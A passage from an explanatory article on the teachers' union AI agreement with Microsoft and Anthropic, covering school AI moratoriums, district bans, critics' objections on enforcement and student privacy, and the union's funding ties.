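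State law determines how much a union can bargain for. New York requires public employers to negotiate over working conditions, while North Carolina prohibits collective bargaining agreements with public employees. Teachers in North Carolina therefore depend much more on district policy and state legislation. State privacy laws can limit what a district does with student data, but they do not normally determine whether a teacher or a principal makes the final decision about a lesson.

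### New York City's moratorium and other district policies

District policy can take effect faster than a labor contract, but the district can also change it faster. In New York City, Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Governor Kathy Hochul announced the one-year moratorium on student use of AI about a week before Microsoft signed the Standard. K-12 Dive reported that Los Angeles announced its own moratorium on student-facing AI the same week and that both districts also limited screen time. Weingarten supported both moratoriums, arguing that students needed to develop their own skills without "cognitive offloading", or leaving the thinking to a machine.

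The moratorium covers students' use of AI, so it does not appear to stop New York teachers from planning a lesson with Claude for Teachers. It also does not give teachers a right to refuse if a principal asks them to use the tool. It does limit some teachers' choices, since a middle school teacher who wants a class to test a chatbot's claims has to wait until the moratorium ends.

Mulgrew said teachers should examine the platforms themselves and "start deciding what is appropriate at each grade level", Gioino reported in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (2026). He told Sparks that teachers already trained in AI should begin this review before the city considers lifting the moratorium. If the city agreed, these teachers would help choose the tools, which would give them more influence than the human review rule does. A union could ask for the same arrangement in a contract, so that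 it didn't depend on who was mayor.

Districts can also ban Claude for Teachers. Cognitive Resonance noted in July that the district where Joe Phillips works was banning it over student privacy. Phillips shared Mark Racine's objection to bypassing districts, adding that "teachers aren't privacy attorneys". The Standard allows both bans and mandates, and either one overrides teachers who disagree.

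### Criticism of the Standard and the union

Most of the published criticism of the Standard dates from Microsoft's signing in September. Josh Golin, the executive director of the advocacy group Fairplay, applauded the unions' leadership but said they "should never have been in this position in the first place". Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* quoted his argument that Congress and the states should have set standards for the whole industry. He wanted state attorneys general to be able to enforce those standards, and a private right of action so that people who are harmed could sue.

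Golin also objected that the agreement leaves schools to enforce the contract, which he said they are "not in a position to do". Anthropic's terms support his objection. A small district would have to notice a breach, document it, wait 30 days and perhaps hire a lawyer, and it might recover only $100. A state attorney general could investigate on behalf of every district in the state. A private right of action would also let teachers and parents sue, which neither the Standard nor FERPA does.

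Weingarten's answer at the Microsoft announcement was that "we can get angrier and angrier, or we can act decisively". She does not treat the contract as a substitute for legislation, and when Anthropic signed in November, she told Modan she hoped the safeguards would one day be "embedded in law". Her position is a fair reply to the charge that the unions shouldn't have done the work, because the alternative in 2026 was mostly no rules. It is a weaker reply to Golin's worry that the agreement could persuade policymakers that they no longer need to act. Whether it does depends on how legislators read the agreement, and the AFT's description of it as "ironclad" could make them less likely to act.

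Golin's broadest criticism was that the agreement avoids the question of whether students should use AI in school at all. Fairplay wants a five-year pause on generative AI products in schools. Golin's objection applies less directly to a product that only adults may use.

The doubts about privacy also concern the Microsoft agreement. Sparks, who asked how "ironclad" its protections were, gave an example of how a student could be re-identified from separate pieces of information. The example combines a student's essay about a family fight on vacation in Maine, another teacher's request for AI help with a letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after a trip to Maine, and notes on a reading group for students with dyslexia. Together, these could reveal the student's identity, disability and family crisis.

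This also makes enforcement harder, because a district cannot easily tell whether someone could trace a company's de-identified technical data back to a student. The Standard makes the company prove that it followed the rules for the separate safety exception, but does not expressly do so for technical data. A district that suspected a breach involving technical data might therefore have to prove it with evidence that only Anthropic holds.

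Other critics object to the union's role. In *An Uncomfortable Union*, Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney of firstfish compare AI companies' funding of the Academy to Philip Morris paying for courses on nicotine addiction. They argue that the companies want to replace teachers and that unions should refuse their money. They cite as a precedent the AFT's break with the Gates Foundation, which gave the union almost $11 million between 2009 and 2014. Weingarten announced in 2014 that the union was cutting ties after members objected to the foundation's influence on teacher evaluation.

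The AFT calls its partnerships a matter of "strategic necessity, not blind trust". In its *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs*, the union argues that AI will reach schools anyway and that members are better off if it is "at the table". It adds that it endorses no particular company and that its legal and technical experts hold its partners accountable. The binding agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic are the best evidence for the union's case for partnering, since it might not have obtained them otherwise.

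The claim that the AFT endorses no company is harder to accept now, because the Standard calls itself a "seal of excellence" and Anthropic can use it when approaching schools. Revoking the seal would embarrass both Anthropic and the AFT, which awarded it, and could put part of the Academy's funding at risk. The AFT lost a donor when it left the Gates Foundation, but if it broke with Anthropic, it could also lose a founding partner of its own training program.

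None of this shows that the AFT would be lenient with Anthropic, and it has good reason to be strict, because its members would be the first to suffer from a bad product. But the talks, the time allowed for a fix and the decision to revoke could all be kept private, so a teacher who reported a problem might never learn whether the Academy had pursued it. The Academy could ease that concern by publishing how many complaints it receives about each company and how long each takes to resolve.
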